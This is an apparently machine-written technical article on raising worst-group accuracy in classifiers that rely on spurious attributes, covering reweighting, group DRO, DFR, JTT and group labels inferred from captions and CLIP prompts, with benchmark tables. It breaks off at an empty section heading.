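# Retraining for worst-group robustness with group labels inferred from language descriptions

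## What are group labels, and how do they raise worst-group accuracy?

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into classes. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize its average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. A classifier trained this way can score well on average and still fail on a small part of the data because it relies on a spurious attribute, which is a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it.

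The best-known remedies retrain the classifier with group labels, which record each example's class and its value of the spurious attribute. Human annotators usually provide these labels, which is expensive. Some researchers therefore try to infer them from language. They identify the spurious attribute from a caption, a medical report or a sentence written by a person, then use a model to predict which examples have it.

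### Four groups of birds

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) have an ocean or lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds have a forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious attribute.

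A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, 240 images in total.

Real networks are not quite that extreme. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way and measured its test accuracy on each group.

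| Group | Training images | Accuracy, background only | Accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 96.5% |

The network's average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. *SAGE* (2026) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each kind of background in the test set, and the network averages 91.2% on those images. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, as do most later papers. With that weighting, the same network averages about 98.1%, even though the network misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land.

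In symbols, each example has an input $x$, a class $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute. Its group is the pair $g = (y, a)$, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ on group $g$ is the probability that $f(x) = y$ for an example from that group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big)$$

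*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes worst-group accuracy as a guide to performance when the test data are heavily skewed towards the hardest group. A minority group breaks the usual pairing of class and attribute, as waterbirds on land do. The 56 images of waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set. A classifier could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy, so ordinary training puts little weight on getting them right.

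### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur in this literature.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men are the minority group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Pairing each identity with each class gives 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, so researchers often train on a coarse version that records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight.

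MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence correlate with contradiction, and the smallest group consists of pairs whose second sentence is entailed but contains a negation word.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted the groups:

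| Dataset | Class | Training examples by attribute value |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women; 1,387 men |
| CelebA | Not blond | 71,629 women; 66,874 men |
| CivilComments, coarse | Toxic | 17,784 with an identity; 12,731 without |
| CivilComments, coarse | Non-toxic | 90,337 with an identity; 148,186 without |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 11,158 with negation; 57,498 without |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 1,521 with negation; 67,376 without |
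| MultiNLI | Neutral | 1,992 with negation; 66,630 without |

The benchmarks have lasted. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest use of group labels is to make small groups count for more. If the training set has $n$ examples and group $g$ has $n_g$ of them, the loss of each example in the group gets the weight

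$$w_g = \frac{n}{n_g}$$

For Waterbirds, this gives weights of 4,795 / 3,498 = 1.37 for a landbird on land, 26.1 for a landbird on water, 85.6 for a waterbird on land and 4.54 for a waterbird on water. Each group's size times its weight is 4,795, so each group has a quarter of the total weight. One waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

Upsampling reaches the same balance by drawing examples from small groups more often. If each draw picks one of the four groups with equal probability and then a random image from that group, then over 4,795 draws each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 21 times on average, while about seven in ten images of landbirds on land are never drawn. Sagawa and colleagues trained their weighted baseline this way and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%.

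Large networks can fit the training set perfectly, and once the loss on every example is close to zero, reweighting hardly changes it. Reweighting therefore requires a way to stop the network from fitting every example, such as a strong penalty on large parameters or ending training early. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training runs with upsampling or upweighting. Those runs balanced classes rather than groups, but the suspected cause, overfitting to a few heavily repeated minority examples, is also a risk when balancing groups.

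Subsampling instead discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all, which is less than 5% of the data. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that subsampling the majority worked in large models where upweighting the minority failed. Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with subsampling, and the result held up over long training without special regularization.

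Discarding data does matter on MultiNLI. Only a small share of its sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the spurious attribute explains little of the data, and balancing the six groups discards about 96% of the training set. Subsampling reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy, barely above the 67.6% from ordinary training in the same experiments.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights settle in advance how much each group counts, whether or not the classifier finds that group hard. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets the weights during training, according to the losses. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

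$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Jumping to whichever group is worst at each moment makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and alternate between updating the weights and updating the model:

1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
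2. Multiply that group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the model, scaled by $q_g$.

When a group has a high loss, its weight increases and the model takes larger steps on its examples. As its loss falls, the other groups' weights catch up. The weights shift gradually. With a step size of 0.01, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by about 1.02 before rescaling, and a hundred such draws multiply it by about 7.

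Group DRO has the same problem as reweighting when the network fits the training set perfectly, because then no group has a high training loss. With standard settings on CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%. This regularization keeps the model from fitting every group perfectly, so the objective determines which groups it fits worse.

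For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights can match group DRO. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so this is not guaranteed for them. The group DRO paper gives a toy example with two data points in which group DRO holds the worst loss to 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Both approaches so far train the whole network with group labels for the whole training set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, noticed that much of this may be unnecessary. They trained a network in the ordinary way on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its final layer,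 which turns the learned features into a class, put too much weight on the background.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits only that layer:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final linear layer and use the rest of the network, unchanged, to turn each held-out image into a list of features.
3. From held-out data with group labels, keep all of the smallest group and an equal random sample of every other group.
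4. Fit a logistic regression from features to classes on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of useless features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples and average the resulting weights.

The held-out data are normally the validation set. In Waterbirds, this set has 1,199 images, with 133 in each of the two smallest groups, so each balanced set has 532 images and the refit takes little computing time. In the reproduction by Le and colleagues, DFR raised accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6% on waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% on landbirds on water, but lowered it by four points on landbirds on land. DFR also raised worst-group accuracy on a dataset of skin-lesion photographs, though some of the features it kept still responded to the spurious attribute, coloured patches stuck to the skin.

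The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. The upweighting figures come from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper, and the rest come from a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Where it needs group labels for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Upweighting | Training set | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 | – |
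| Subsampling | Training set | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Training set | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

The bottom two rows show the accuracy that inferred group labels have to match. The top row is less reliable than it looks, because Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA from ordinary training alone. They searched more widely over training settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which also requires group labels, but only for the validation set. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead, every method lost at least ten points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks.

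### Guessing the groups from errors

True group labels are hard to obtain. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spread Spurious Attribute* that an annotator has to understand both the class and the spurious attribute. Someone also has to identify the attribute before annotation can start. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, name the need for group labels as a main obstacle to using group DRO and DFR in practice.

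One way around this is to use the examples a classifier gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) builds on the observation that a network learns the easy pairing of class and background early in training. Its method, JTT, trains a network normally for a limited time and collects the training examples it misclassifies into an error set. It then trains a new network on the whole training set, with each error-set example repeated many times (100 times for Waterbirds). JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Across the four benchmarks, it closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

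JTT still relies on true group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

The error set is also a rough guess at the groups. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the set. The paper's figures for the other groups imply that more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, a majority group, and about a quarter was landbirds on water. Waterbirds are rare in the training data, so a briefly trained network misclassifies many of them whatever the background.

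Repeating the waterbirds on water helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. But when Liu and colleagues swapped each misclassified image for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. JTT therefore benefits mostly from the group information in its errors, and the individual images matter little.

Yet an error set is a list of images from at least three groups, with no group names and no record that the background sets them apart. A developer cannot tell from the list whether the method has found a real spurious attribute, a rare class or a batch of wrong class labels. Balancing the four groups would also require the backgrounds of the thousands of images that the network classified correctly, which the list does not give.

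### Describe, tag, retrain

An inferred group label fills that gap by combining the class, which the dataset already supplies, with a predicted value $\hat a$ of the attribute: $\hat g = (y, \hat a)$. Language is not the only source of such predictions. Nam and colleagues train an attribute predictor with the help of a small set of true group labels. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, manage without any, by looking for an attribute whose link to the class differs between two datasets. Pipelines that go through language have three steps:

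1. **Describe.** A captioner, a language model, an existing report or a person produces a failure description, a word or sentence that names what the misclassified examples have in common. For Waterbirds it might be "forest in the background".
2. **Tag.** A model decides for each example which value of the named attribute it has. For images this is often a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits a picture. The tag and the known class together give the inferred group label.
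3. **Retrain.** The inferred labels take the place of true ones in reweighting, subsampling, group DRO or DFR.

Errors can occur in both describing and tagging. A description error names the wrong attribute or misses one that matters, so even perfect tagging puts examples in the wrong groups. A tagging error gives an example the wrong value of a correctly named attribute. Small groups are especially vulnerable to tagging errors. If a tagger mistook the background of 5% of the waterbirds on water, 53 of them would join the 56 real waterbirds on land, and images from a majority group would make up nearly half of the group whose accuracy most needs to improve.

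## How do captions of a classifier's errors become group labels?

Bias-to-Text (B2T) uses captions to name the attribute behind a classifier's errors. An error set such as JTT's does not identify this attribute. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) used a captioning model to describe each image that a classifier got wrong, then looked for words that recurred across the captions. If many captions of misclassified waterbirds mention a forest, forest backgrounds are a likely cause of the errors.

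The pipeline has six steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, run it on the validation set, and split each class into correctly and wrongly classified images.
2. Caption the wrongly classified images.
3. Extract up to 20 common keywords per class from the captions.
4. Score each keyword by how much better it fits the wrong images than the correct ones, and keep those that score above 1.0.
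5. Turn the remaining keywords into prompts, and tag each training image with the attribute value whose prompts fit it best.
6. Combine the tags with the known classes and run group DRO on the resulting groups.

### From errors to keywords

The default captioner is ClipCap, which was trained on images and captions from the web. The makers of that collection replaced many specific names with general terms, which is probably why ClipCap's captions so often use "biological species" for a bird and "actor" or "person" for a celebrity. The YAKE algorithm then extracts keywords of up to three words from the captions, using only statistics of the text.

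The keywords for the waterbird class come from only about 65 short captions, because the Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds and the classifier misclassifies about a quarter of them.

A keyword found this way usually names the minority group. For the blond class in CelebA, the keyword is "man", because the classifier misclassifies blond men.

### Scoring the keywords

Some words are common in the captions of errors simply because they are common in all captions. "Bird" is an obvious example. To filter these out, Kim and colleagues use CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors of length one that point in similar directions when the phrase fits the image. For a keyword $a$ and a set of images $D$, the average similarity is

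$$\text{sim}(a, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} f_{\text{image}}(x) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(a)$$

and the keyword's score is the difference between the wrong and the correct images of one class:

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scores 2.85. The misclassified waterbirds look more like "bamboo" to CLIP than the correctly classified ones do. "Bird" fits both sets about equally well and scores −0.09, so the cutoff removes it. (A difference between two averages of this kind cannot exceed 2, so the published scores must be on a larger scale, presumably multiplied by 100. The gap for "bamboo" would then be about 0.03.)

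As evidence that the score measures the strength of a spurious attribute, Kim and colleagues rank all waterbird images by their similarity to a keyword and check whether the classifier gets the highest-ranked images wrong. For "bamboo", a correctly classified image ranks above a misclassified one only 29% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. Across keywords, this figure has a correlation of −0.95 with the score. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities compare the same CLIP similarities on the same two sets of images, so they would almost have to be correlated.

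The captions provide a more independent check. The classifier recognizes 86.0% of blond people in the CelebA validation set, but only 38.2% of those whose caption contains "man". The agreement is imperfect, since accuracy is even lower, at 27.8%, when the caption contains "player", yet that word scores only 0.42 and falls below the cutoff.

Another test uses the keywords without retraining. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". On Waterbirds, these prompts gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.3%. Adding backgrounds from keywords with positive scores to the prompts raised it to 61.7%, while adding keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. Adding the dataset's own group names, such as "water", raised it only to 53.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with the plain prompts, 80.0% with positive keywords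 and 72.9% with negative ones. The score therefore separates useful keywords from useless ones, and a specific keyword can work better than the dataset's group name.

### From keywords to groups

The next step is to decide which training images have the attribute. The supplement to the conference version, *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2024), lists the words that went into the prompts:

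| Dataset | Attribute value | Words in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land background | forest, woods, tree, branch |
| Waterbirds | Water background | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake |
| CelebA | Male | man, male |
| CelebA | Not male | (empty) |

Each word goes into several short phrases, such as "bird on a forest" and "fowl and a forest", and each phrase goes into the general templates that CLIP's developers wrote for classifying photographs. An image gets the label "land" if its nearest prompt contains one of the land words. For CelebA, each prompt that mentions a man has a counterpart without the word, and an image's label depends on which kind of prompt is nearest.

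"Bamboo" is missing from the list, even though it is one of the highest-scoring keywords in the main text. It is also missing from a separate table of waterbird keywords in the appendix, where the only four words that score above 1.0 are the four in the prompts. The same words and scores appear in an earlier version of the work, Kim, Mo and colleagues' *Bias-to-Text* (2023). The prompts therefore seem to date from an earlier run of the keyword search, and "bamboo", the main text's best example of a keyword, played no part in producing the groups.

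This probably made little difference, because Sagawa and colleagues took the land backgrounds from photographs of bamboo forests and broadleaf forests, so a picture of bamboo should still be closer to "forest" than to "ocean". But it shows that the published group labels did not come from a single automatic run. Someone also left out "rocks", which passed the cutoff for landbirds with a score of 1.02 but could describe either background, and added "male", which is not among the extracted keywords. Kim and colleagues say they want to assist human judgement, not replace it.

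For tagging, they used a smaller version of CLIP than for scoring. Its tags identified blond men and waterbirds on land much better than the classifier's own confidence did, and better than two earlier methods, Domino and Failure Direction, which look for clusters or directions of errors among CLIP's image vectors.

### Retraining with the inferred groups

Kim and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 with group DRO on the inferred groups. They took the figures for the other methods from the paper that introduced CNC, a method that trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class for which an ordinary classifier predicts different classes. All figures are percentages.

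| Method | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, Waterbirds | Average, CelebA | Average, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7 ± 2.1 | 62.6 ± 0.3 | 94.9 | 97.3 |
| JTT | 81.5 ± 1.7 | 83.8 ± 1.2 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
| CNC | 88.8 ± 0.9 | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| Group DRO, B2T groups | 90.4 ± 0.9 | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 93.2 | 92.1 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 90.0 ± 1.5 | 89.9 ± 1.3 | 93.3 | 91.5 |

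The improvement over ordinary training is large, at 42.7 points on CelebA and 28.1 on Waterbirds. The lead over group DRO with true labels is only 0.4 points on CelebA and 0.8 on Waterbirds, which in both cases is smaller than the spread of the true-label results alone. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point on CelebA and 0.8 on Waterbirds. The CelebA test set also has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, 0.4 points amounts to less than one photograph.

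Kim and colleagues suggest that B2T may have done better because the true labels are noisy, but the differences are so small that there is little to explain. The suggestion is also more plausible for CelebA than for Waterbirds. Annotators can misjudge a face, but the background label in Waterbirds comes from the photograph that the dataset's makers pasted behind the bird. That label could be misleading only if, for example, a photograph of a lake shows mostly trees. The test groups also come from the same kind of labels, so a classifier trained on cleaner groups would still be tested on noisy ones.

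B2T's lead over the true labels on CelebA reversed when Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the comparison in *Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias*. They ran group DRO on B2T keywords and on true labels. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 87.2% with B2T and 91.7% with the true labels. On Waterbirds the two were again close, at 88.9% and 88.7%. If noise in the true labels were the reason for B2T's earlier lead, B2T should have kept that lead, at least on CelebA. However, Zhao and colleagues were presenting a competing method and used their own list of B2T keywords, so their results may understate what B2T can do.

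Kim and colleagues' appendix gives similar evidence from a further experiment on MetaShift, a dataset of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. B2T found the words "street" and "parked" for the misclassified cats and "room" and "sleeping" for the misclassified dogs. The table gives worst-group accuracy as the minority groups' share of the training data shrinks from 12% to 1%.

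| Method | 2 classes, 12% | 2 classes, 6% | 2 classes, 1% | 10 classes, 12% | 10 classes, 6% | 10 classes, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.0 | 47.9 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO, B2T groups | 74.5 | 69.9 | 51.6 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 77.8 | 70.6 | 52.6 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 66.3 |

True labels did better in five of the six settings, usually by about a point. Together, these results suggest that B2T's groups come close to true groups on data where the spurious attribute is easy to see and name. They give no good reason to think that inferred groups are better.

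B2T probably still depended on true group labels for tuning, as JTT does. According to the supplement, Kim and colleagues chose the training settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They do not say whether the groups in that set were true or inferred, but they say they followed the procedure of Sagawa and colleagues, who used true groups.

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a useless keyword. When they added "face" to "man" for CelebA, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, from 90.4% to 90.0%. They argue that a meaningless keyword does no harm because it only splits the data at random. The experiment supports this when the right keyword is also present, but it does not test what happens when the right keyword is missing.

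B2T can also describe the errors that remain after retraining. Kim and colleagues applied it to the classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues had trained with true groups. "Man" no longer came up for blond people, nor did "bamboo" for waterbirds. "Forest" still came up for waterbirds, and its score had dropped only from 2.27 to 1.97, well above the cutoff. The classifier made fewer errors, but they were still more common in front of trees.

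### Changing the captioner or the scoring model

The method depends on two models that have weaknesses, so Kim and colleagues repeated the keyword search with five captioners: ClipCap, BLIP, BLIP-2, CoCa and LLaVA.

| Keyword | Captioners that produced it |
|---|---|
| man, forest, bamboo, beach | All five |
| boat | All except ClipCap |
| ocean | BLIP, BLIP-2, CoCa |
| woods | ClipCap, BLIP-2 |
| rainforest, lake | ClipCap only |

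All five captioners produced at least one good word for each known spurious attribute, and they differed mainly in the synonyms. Replacing YAKE with another extraction algorithm, or with a simple count of word frequency, still yielded "man", "forest" and "water". This is reassuring, but the benchmarks are an easy test because almost any description of these pictures would mention a man or a forest.

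The choice of scoring model matters more than the consistent rankings suggest:

| Keyword | CLIP | BLIP | OpenCLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2.23 | 4.04 |
| player | 0.35 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 2.67 |
| face | −0.28 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 1.46 |
| actress | −1.63 | −1.68 | −2.48 | −4.25 |
| bamboo forest | 3.61 | 5.22 | 4.68 | 9.85 |
| woods | 2.24 | 3.47 | 4.43 | 7.08 |
| bird | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.67 | −0.70 |
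| pond | −0.27 | −0.92 | −0.63 | −1.69 |

All four models rank the keywords for each class in the same order but score them on different scales. For blond people, a cutoff of 1.0 keeps only "man" with CLIP, "man" and "player" with OpenCLIP, and "man", "player" and "face" with BLIP-2. With CLIP, "man" only just passes. Anyone who uses B2T on new data therefore has to choose the cutoff again, without known groups to check it against.

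Captioners can also make the same mistakes as the classifier. One of the highest-scoring keywords for misclassified landbirds is "seagull", with a score of 3.10. Those images show landbirds on water, so ClipCap presumably inferred the bird from the background, just as the classifier did. In Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes is "cave". ClipCap captioned one of these photographs, from a home in Tanzania, "the cave is full of surprises", although it shows no cave. Kim and colleagues had to interpret the keyword themselves, and their sensible guess is that it reflects dark rooms in poorer homes.

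Scoring can't recover a keyword that never appears in the captions. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2023 version and suggested combining several captioners. Zhao and colleagues give hair length as an example of a detail captioners seldom mention. The problem is worse outside ordinary photography. When Kim and colleagues ran ClipCap on chest X-rays, it produced captions such as "broken nose", and for satellite images it produced little more than "city from the air". They concluded that such fields need their own captioners.

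### Captioning the training set instead of the errors

B2T needs a trained classifier and enough errors to caption, but Zhao and colleagues find keywords without either. They caption every training image with BLIP and ask GPT-4 which words are unusually common in the captions of each class. CLIP then checks each word much as in B2T, but compares one class with the others instead of misclassified images with correctly classified ones. This finds the majority pairing directly, for example "lake" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds. They use the five best words per class as prompts for tagging, then train with group DRO.

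Worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, slightly above Zhao and colleagues' version of B2T on both. The CelebA result was still 2.8 points below group DRO with true labels, and true labels also led on CelebA with two other networks, by 2.2 and 1.1 points. These gaps are uncertain too, because Zhao and colleagues report no spreads and the test group is small. In a group of 180 blond men, 2.8 points is about five photographs. A drawback of the approach is that a word can be typical of a class without causing any errors, which B2T guards against by using the classifier's errors.

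Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, also caption the whole training set. Their method, Learning beyond Classes (LBC), treats every noun and adjective that occurs at least ten times in the captions as an attribute, instead of choosing a keyword. This gives 144 attributes for Waterbirds and 345 for CelebA, with about four per image. LBC assigns an attribute to an image if the caption contains the word, rather than using CLIP to detect it.

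LBC then measures how much each word matters to the classifier. For a class $c$ and a word $a$, let $M_{\text{with}}$ be the classifier's accuracy on images of that class whose captions contain the word, and $M_{\text{without}}$ its accuracy on the rest. The spuriousness score is

$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh \left| \log \frac{M_{\text{with}}}{M_{\text{without}}} \right|$$

If the classifier gets 50% of waterbirds right when the caption mentions a forest and 90% when it does not, the score is 0.53. The score is zero if the two accuracies are equal. Because the score is an absolute value, a word counts whether it helps or misleads the classifier. Removing the absolute value lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.3% to 79.2%.

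Retraining works as follows:

1. Represent each training image by a list of numbers, one per word. The number is the word's score for the image's class if the caption contains the word, and zero otherwise.
2. Sort the images into three clusters with similar lists, using the k-means algorithm.
3. Give each image a finer label that combines its class and its cluster. Two classes and three clusters make six labels.
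4. Replace the classifier's final layer with one that predicts the six labels, and train the network on batches that draw equally from the clusters within each class. Classes whose clusters differ more in size get a larger share of the batch.
5. Recompute the scores and clusters with the updated network, and repeat.

At test time, the network predicts one of the six labels and ignores the cluster part. The clusters serve as groups, but they are unnamed and need not match any single attribute. Zheng and colleagues found that balanced sampling within each class contributed most to the result. Just training the network to predict the caption words as an extra task gave 71.7% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, little better than ordinary training.

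LBC can tolerate captions that are consistently wrong. In CelebA, the captioner wrote "christmas tree" for several portraits that merely had reddish backgrounds, and "phone" whenever people held a hand to their face. These words are wrong, but they still pick out images that have something in common. B2T could not use them as easily, because it uses CLIP to search the training set for images that match the word's actual meaning.

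The drawback is that nobody may notice which attribute causes the errors. The ten highest-scoring words for waterbirds include "forest", "tree" and "branch", but also "photo" and "middle". The list for blond people includes "apple", "flag", "blow dryer" and "scarf", but not "man". A word needs only ten appearances to qualify, so a few chance errors can give a rare word a high score.

To choose the final model without group labels, Zheng and colleagues compute the accuracy on validation images that share a caption word and average this over all the words. LBC then reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.2% on CelebA. Choosing with true validation group labels raised these to 88.1% and 87.4%. The lack of labels therefore lowered accuracy by less than a point on Waterbirds but by six points on CelebA, the dataset where the list of high-scoring words left out the known spurious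 attribute. If B2T did use true validation groups, its 90.7% and 90.4% should be compared with LBC's second pair of figures, which reduces B2T's lead on CelebA from nine points to three.

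## How well can a vision-language model tag a named attribute?

The results of B2T and similar pipelines reflect errors in both describing the attribute and tagging it. Starting from a correct description isolates the tagging errors. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg et al., 2024) does this with a method called Prompting for Robustness (PfR). A person describes the spurious attribute in a line of text, a model such as CLIP uses that text to tag every training example, and group DRO fits a classifier to the resulting groups. The method relies on the observation that CLIP recognizes the background of a Waterbirds image far more reliably than it recognizes the bird.

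### Tagging with two prompts

CLIP can tag an attribute without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot tagging:

1. Write a prompt for each value of the attribute. Setlur and colleagues used "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest".
2. Turn the prompts into vectors with CLIP's text encoder, $\phi_T$, and the image with its image encoder, $\phi_I$.
3. Give the image the value whose prompt vector is closer to the image vector.

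Because all the vectors have length one, the image $x$ gets the value of the first prompt, $t_1$, rather than the second, $t_2$, when

$$\phi_I(x) \cdot \big(\phi_T(t_1) - \phi_T(t_2)\big) > 0$$

The tagger is therefore a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. It has the same form as the final layer that DFR refits, but its weights come from two phrases instead of labelled data.

The tag depends only on the difference between the two prompts' text vectors, so wording that shifts both equally has no effect. The rule also always assigns one of the two tags, so a bird against a plain sky still gets "water" or "forest".

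### The background is easier than the bird

Setlur and colleagues compared this tagging with CLIP's zero-shot prediction of the class, which works the same way. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent.

| What CLIP predicts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.4 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Class, with an instruction to ignore the attribute | 61.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 90.3 |
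| Class and attribute together | 57.4 | 88.2 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| Attribute | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 99.2 |

In the worst group, CLIP is 31 points better at tagging the background than at classifying the bird. The exact gap depends on the CLIP version and the prompts. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5% for the bird.

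Even 3.7% wrong tags in the Waterbirds training set would be about 176 images, three times the number of waterbirds on land.

Setlur and colleagues describe the CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious attribute, which reverses the usual arrangement, probably by mistake. Their worst-group accuracy for ordinary training is 54.8%, close to what others report for predicting blond hair, and 99.2% is more plausible for gender than for hair colour. The 95.0% in the table is therefore most likely CLIP's worst-group accuracy at tagging gender.

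Telling CLIP to ignore the attribute raised worst-group accuracy by only two points on Waterbirds. This is unsurprising because CLIP's text encoder was not built to follow instructions, and an instruction that appears in both prompts largely cancels out. On CelebA, the same change raised both worst-group and average accuracy by nine points, although Setlur and colleagues describe the effect of such instructions as insubstantial. The gap between the two accuracies stayed at about 3.5 points, so the new prompts seem to have made CLIP better at recognizing the class in general without making it rely less on the attribute. On two text benchmarks, where language models made the predictions, the instruction lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points on CivilComments and raised it by 1.4 on MultiNLI.

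### Why the attribute is easier

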